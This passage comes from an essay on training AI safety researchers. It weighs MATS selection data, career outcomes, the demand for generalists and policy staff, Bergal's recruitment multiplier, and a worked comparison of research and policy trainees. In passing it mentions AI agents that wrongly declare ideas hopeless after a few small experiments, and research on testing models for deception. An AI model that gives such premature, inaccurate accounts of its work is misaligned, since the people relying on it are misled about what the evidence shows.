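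Training programmes do some of this screening before anyone reaches a government. MATS made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026. But MATS (2026) found that it was hard to tell from an application who would do well. In three recent cohorts, what MATS knew about fellows when they applied explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in how their mentors later rated them. Scores on an automated coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings.

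Those figures make selection look slightly worse than it is, because they only cover people whom MATS had already admitted. A test that screens out hopeless applicants may be little help in distinguishing among the rest, much as height is little help in predicting which professional basketball player is best. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* similarly concludes that a programme can at best identify the people least likely to succeed, and that ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork.

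A selective programme also protects its own reputation better than the field's. Because nobody licenses the profession, the 2,000 or so people whom MATS turned away can still call themselves AI safety researchers, publish online and answer journalists' questions.

Officials would recognise credentials such as a doctorate. Transformer argues that credentials, peer review and years of training bring other sciences a great deal of public trust, which alignment researchers gave up when they built their own institutions. But a strict requirement for credentials would shut out some of the people governments most need, because many good alignment researchers learned the work in short fellowships or at companies.

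Peer review tests the research directly but is slow for a subject that changes this fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviews in computer science can also be poor, because overworked academics sometimes hand the job to ChatGPT. The RAND dispute suggests that outsiders also have to trust whoever did the reviewing. A congressional committee cited RAND's report as a failure even though RAND could truthfully point to its own review process.

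A sensible compromise is to publish quickly but have independent experts check the few results that a law or release decision is likely to depend on. It would help if some of them came from outside the field and had no particular wish to find that models are dangerous. This takes much less work than reviewing everything, and it protects the work that the field's reputation mostly depends on.

### Whether useless research can train useful people

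Many doctoral theses have few readers, yet employers still value the people who wrote them. Alignment research could likewise contribute more through the people it trains than through its papers.

The best comparison is a study by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues of people who had taken a combined medical degree and doctorate, which trains doctors to do research. They had publication data for 593 graduates of two programmes. The number and impact of the papers each person published during the doctorate, along with other measures, didn't predict whether they ended up in the kind of workplace the degree was meant to prepare them for. So a disappointing publication record doesn't necessarily mean the training was wasted. But the study measured where people worked, not how good their judgment was, and everyone in this group had completed a doctorate. It provides no evidence about people who learned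 nothing from theirs.

Researchers' descriptions of their work give a better idea of how research might build judgment. In a collection of tips in *leogao's Shortform*, the alignment researcher leogao warns that a good idea can take many tries before it works, that a long and complex project will almost certainly contain a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work, and that fast feedback is incredibly important. Somebody who has lost a month to such a bug will look for one in an AI system's results, and somebody who has seen an idea work on the tenth attempt is less likely to believe an agent that calls an idea hopeless after three small experiments. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made roughly that mistake.

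These effects require a topic on which people find out when they are wrong, but the topic need not be important. A newcomer who studies an unimportant question with a checkable answer may learn more than one who spends a year on the deepest problem in alignment and never gets a clear result. This complicates the case against streetlighting, which may be bad for the field's results but still train people well.

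Researchers learn bad judgment when they are rewarded for the wrong thing. Suppose a student tries 20 versions of a test, reports the one in which the model looks most deceptive, and gets an excited response online and a job offer. The student has learned that this is how to do research, and in a few years may teach it to others. If the comparison between scheming research and the ape experiments is right, some alignment researchers are getting this sort of training now. They will become more confident with experience without becoming more accurate, and an official or an executive will find that very hard to notice.

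A safer programme would have its fellows try to reproduce other people's results and reward them for finding that a result was false. It could also give them finished papers with known mistakes and see how many they catch. These exercises add little to the literature, but they train the ability to recognise faulty research, which three of the four indirect effects depend on.

### What happens to people after research programmes

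Career records show that people can stay in the field without publishing. According to figures in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 53 of 199 fellows (27%) from six MATS groups had no publication in the programme's tracker after having at least a year or so to publish. MATS also says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures describe the same people, at least 7% stayed without a tracked publication, and the real share could be much higher.

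Fellows from other programs seem to stay in the field at a similar rate. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay roughly estimated from 647 profiles that around 80% were still working in AI safety. He found most of the profiles through LinkedIn, where someone who has left the field has less reason to mention an old fellowship. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, which could mean they were still learning or couldn't find a job.

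A few of these careers do look like indirect effects of research training. Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023, concluded that deception by models was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it, and founded Apollo. OpenAI has since allowed Apollo to work inside the company. His judgment about what was missing mattered more than any one paper he might have written that year. But he had also nearly finished a doctorate in machine learning and had been preparing for this work since 2015, so MATS deserves only part of the credit.

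Having a job in AI safety is also poor evidence of good judgment or influence. MATS asks mentors to rate a fellow's skill, execution, knowledge and commitment to the mission separately, but a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in their answers. So the ratings can't show whether a fellow with weak results had unusually good judgment. MATS admits in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

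MATS could learn more from the applicants it almost admitted. It put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026. If ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork, luck probably decided between many of these people and the weakest of the 120 who got offers. MATS could follow both groups for a few years, excluding anyone later admitted from the list, and give everyone the same flawed papers to review. With so few people, the comparison would reveal only a large difference. But if the fellows caught no more mistakes than the waitlisted applicants, it would be hard to argue that a few months of alignment research had taught them judgment.

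## Whether people trained for other roles would do more

If alignment researchers matter mainly for their influence, expertise or public weight, spending years teaching them to run experiments may be a roundabout way to get those things. For example, a funder who wants ministers to get better advice could train advisers directly, instead of paying for a research fellowship and hoping that some of the fellows end up advising ministers.

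### Why the coincidence looks suspicious

Gregory Lewis described the general problem in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she mostly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but Eleanor has good reason to suspect he started with the opera and then looked for arguments.

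Part of Lewis's reasoning is statistical. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best runner is rarely the best thrower. Top athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Even if they didn't, many people run almost as fast as the champion, and one of them will probably throw farther.

Suppose there are six kinds of training, including research, policy and journalism, and that each kind's value for one purpose is independent of its value for the others. The kind that is best for producing research then has a 1 in 6 chance of also being best for supplying government experts, and a (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, chance of being best for all four indirect effects.

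The real chance is higher because the purposes overlap. Lewis considered such a coincidence less surprising when the two aims are closely related, when there are few options, or when a few options are far better than the rest. Checking AI-written research is so similar to doing research that the same training could easily be best for both. It would be much more surprising if that training were also best for building public support for caution.

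Lewis also suggested watching what people do after their reasons change. Someone who comes to believe that influence matters more than papers should want to change something, if only which researchers to train. A fellowship designed for influence would select for political skill and teach it, but MATS's selection tests mostly measure research ability. That is sensible for a programme meant to produce researchers, but it is a reason for suspicion when somebody defends expanding such a programme mainly for its effects on company politics.

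This criticism doesn't apply to everyone who makes the indirect case. The commenter on Asya Bergal's post who thought that very little impact comes from research didn't claim that research training was the best way to get the other benefits.

Lewis added that a biased person can still be right, and that a weaker claim of convergence is much less suspicious. Research training can be the best option overall without being the best at producing any of the indirect effects. Suppose it scores 10 for research output and 2 for each of the four indirect effects, for a total of 18. Training aimed at just one of those effects scores 8 for that effect, 1 for each of the others and nothing for research, for a total of 11. But if the research is useless, the total for research training falls to 8, below the 11 for the other training.

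So the objection is most damaging to people who think current alignment research is nearly worthless and still want to train many more researchers.

### Which doors research opens

The usual reply is that research gets people into positions they couldn't otherwise get, especially on the safety teams of AI companies. Someone who can't run an experiment won't be testing the next model before its release, however persuasive they are.

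Research may also keep more options open. 80,000 Hours says that people generally find it easier to move from direct work, such as research or policy, into capacity-building than the reverse. A published paper or a reference from a senator impresses employers who have never heard of AI safety, but helping to organise a fellowship may not. People in research also get more training from experienced colleagues.

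In an online discussion about training for other roles, someone with a lot of hiring experience said they could teach a technical person to be an adequate manager, and had done so, but couldn't give a manager with a business degree enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at one organisation until all of them dropped out. These are anecdotes from technical people, who may overrate technical skill. But if they are right, research training is a safer choice for someone who doesn't yet know which role will suit them.

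AI companies are more open to people trained for other roles than this suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, for example, worked on governance at OpenAI, and most of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" weren't alignment researchers. A company needs researchers to test its models, but a lawyer or a product manager can also argue against a release. Research training is therefore a clear advantage for some jobs inside AI companies, but it may not be for the rest.

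### The case for generalists

In 2025, Christopher Clay argued that the routes into AI safety select too heavily for research. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. Many people who now do policy work, advocacy or management first had to prove themselves as researchers, so Clay thought they were probably using their second-best skill. He suggested that someone who just misses a research fellowship, at the 94th percentile for research, might be at the 99th for government work or advocacy.

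That person might equally be at the 60th percentile, and Clay had no data on this. He had spent about 30 hours on the question, mostly talking to people who run organisations, and had himself struggled for six months to find a way in. His best evidence was a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who named leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. Such leaders know which posts they can't fill, but 25 people from one movement could all overlook the same things.

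Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026), in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, made the case for "generalists", such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff, with more figures. They counted around 20 research fellowships and seven for other roles. Organisations they knew of often got dozens of qualified applicants for a research post but between none and five qualified applicants for other posts, even when hundreds applied. They also thought that extra researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI might automate research sooner than most other work.

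The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows for 2026 is partly extrapolated from data that end in late 2024. It also includes fellows in policy research, so it overstates the number training for alignment. The hiring figures come from organisations that Topaz and colleagues chose not to name. Their post also announced a residency for generalists, which gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage.

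They said only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that generalists matter more. A shortage does make the next good hire more valuable than the average one, but someone still has to show that leaving an operations job unfilled does more harm than leaving a research job unfilled.

*AI safety is maturing* reports an independent check for the shortage, based on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from people at governance and field-building organisations. The head of one small research organisation said that hiring generalists was not among its main problems, because it had recently filled its operations post through a personal recommendation. Other organisations struggled to hire, but they mostly lacked senior people who had managed organisations or worked with government and industry, and there might be no shortage of keen juniors.

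One organisation in the interviews had hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Several participants thought similar hires could fill most generalist roles, though a reader doubted that anyone learns the field so fast without a lot of mentoring. For these roles, recruiting someone already trained in another industry may be the cheapest alternative to training a researcher. If the participants are right, a new fellowship for young generalists would fix the wrong problem.

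Some of the shortage may also come from employers' requirements. Topaz and colleagues counted applicants as qualified only if they had strong commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. In the interviews, some employers put commitment first and others put professional skill first, so one employer could overlook a candidate whom another considered excellent. The interviewers were trying to enter the field as generalists at their own expense, and said this biased them towards seeing a gap. They also acknowledged that a period in research might be good preparation for a generalist.

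### The case for ordinary citizens

Research training seems least necessary for building public influence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the field relied for years on a few well-connected experts and now needs a much broader base. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, said that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that organised voters will shape the result. John Sherman, who worked in television and video before he took up the cause, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities.

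Organisers would have plenty of public worry about AI to draw on. In an NBC News poll, AI had lower net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable views) among American voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, calling for a halt to the AI race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

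McCoy and Sherman therefore want to start with jobs, children and data centres, and expect concern about losing control of AI to follow. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects the opposite, because he thinks a movement that takes on everyone's complaints will drop the least popular one. He also thinks it could ruin experts' current credibility. A law against building data centres near schools, for example, could satisfy many protesters without making any model safer.

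Sherman's experience gives some support to Leicht's worry about credibility. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made him its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the companies down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

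The polls show that citizens are unhappy about AI, but nobody has shown that a broader movement would make it easier to pass the laws alignment researchers want. Transformer concedes that there are no hard numbers on this. Still, organised voters in every district would probably sway Congress more than another thousand research fellows would. Researchers seem more useful for making sure that the voters' demands would reduce the danger, which takes far fewer people.

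### Recruiting other people instead

Bergal considers a different alternative, bringing other people into the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she argues that someone who spends a little time recruiting an equally talented friend almost doubles their own lifetime impact. She calls this the multiplier effect.

Suppose a person spends a share *f* of their career on recruitment and adds *n* careers, each as valuable as their own, that would not have happened otherwise. Measured in careers, the total is

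*1 − f + n*

which is better than working alone whenever *n* is greater than *f*. If recruiting the friend takes 1% of a career, the total is 1 − 0.01 + 1 = 1.99. For someone who recruits full time, *f* is 1, so they have to add more than one whole career.

The argument assumes that talented people are fairly easy to persuade, and that the direct work the recruiter gives up is not much better than the work the recruits will do.

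For the first premise, Bergal relies mainly on a survey from 2023. Her team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Unprompted, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Effective altruism conferences were named by 12%, the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, by 11%, and MATS, which was then much smaller, by 2%.

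Bergal notes that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the same kinds of organisation, and that people may have thought of those organisations because their funder was asking. The answers also mostly describe events from 2020 to 2022, before public interest in AI rose sharply.

The survey also covered only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so it can't show how many students went to the same university groups and then chose other work. People who named an influence might have entered the field without it. If somebody needed a student group, a careers call, a retreat and a fellowship to get into the field, all four organisers can truthfully claim to have made the difference, but if each counts a whole career, they will report four careers instead of one.

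The case for working at BlueDot instead of doing research depends heavily on how much its courses raise students' chances of joining AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of its students now have jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join, about 909 would have joined anyway and BlueDot added about 91 careers, or 13 for each of its seven staff. But the 10% is a guess. If the true figure is 1%, BlueDot added about ten careers, or 1.4 for each member of staff, and the choice between working there and doing research becomes quite close.

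Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with capacity-building. For the second premise, she relies on her intuition that many new hires at research and policy organisations would do more good in capacity-building. When she put this to Buck Shlegeris, he said he didn't know how many of them could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, but that anyone who could should strongly consider it.

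Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed with Bergal that the field does too little capacity-building, but thought that capacity-building and direct work support each other. He wanted people who do direct work to spend more of their time on recruitment. One of the careers in Bergal's post is an example. Adam Kaufman joined a student group at Harvard and met Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He later worked at Redwood through MATS and stayed. He thinks that talking to Shlegeris in a hot tub probably made the difference to his getting the job, and he couldn't have had that conversation at a retreat staffed only by professional organisers.

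This limits how far the multiplier can go. If every researcher left to recruit others, the recruits would have nobody to learn from, and somebody eventually has to do the work itself. The argument also doesn't settle what the recruits should train for. MATS, one of the largest recipients of money from Bergal's team, mostly trains researchers, but Bergal would also like to see introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists. Someone could accept her whole argument and still think most new programmes should have nothing to do with research.

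### Comparing two trainees

An invented example shows what the choice between research and policy training depends on. Suppose a research trainee has a 10% chance of getting a safety job at an AI company and a 5% chance of a government post. A policy trainee has no chance of the company job and a 30% chance of the government post. Let *C* be the value of having someone in the company job and *G* the value of having someone in the government post. Ignoring research output, research training is better if

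*0.10C + 0.05G > 0.30G*

which means that *C* must be more than 2.5 times *G*. If the two jobs are equally valuable, the policy trainee produces twice as much on average, 0.30 against 0.15. The research trainee's papers would then have to be worth at least 0.15 of a government post to make up the difference.

Small changes to the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Research training wins if a company job is worth more than |
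|---|---|
| None | 2.5 government posts |
| The policy trainee has a 2% chance of a company job | 3.1 government posts |
| Policy training costs half as much, so the same money trains two people | 5.5 government posts |
| Only 10% of policy trainees get a government post | 0.5 government posts |

The last row could become realistic if funders moved thousands of trainees into policy, since governments have only so many posts to offer.

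The closest thing to a real figure for policy trainees comes from the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in American government offices and think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. An article critical of the fellowship's connections, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reported that the fellowship had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and two departments.

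It would be a mistake to use 90% instead of 30% in the example, which would mean that a company job had to be worth 8.5 government posts. Horizon chooses its fellows carefully, so many of them might have reached government without it. It also finds them their first placement, and some of the later jobs are at think tanks. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, found that every fellow had got a placement but that it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence.

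The figures for research trainees are harder to use. *Apply to MATS 9.0* says that more than 200 alumni work at a list of employers, but the list mixes AI companies with the British institute, RAND and several non-profits. Nobody can calculate the 10% or the 5% from it. MATS does give part of the cost. Each fellow in summer 2026 got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals.

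To replace the invented numbers, each programme would have to publish its cost per trainee and the share of everyone it admitted who held a safety job at an AI company or a government post, say, three years later. It would also have to publish that share for the applicants it only just rejected.

Career records can't show the ratio of *C* to *G*, which varies with the job and with how many people already do it. A funder could ask people who have worked in both places, such as Geoffrey Irving, which decisions would have gone differently without them. Their answers would be rough but better than assuming that one company job is worth 2.5 government posts.
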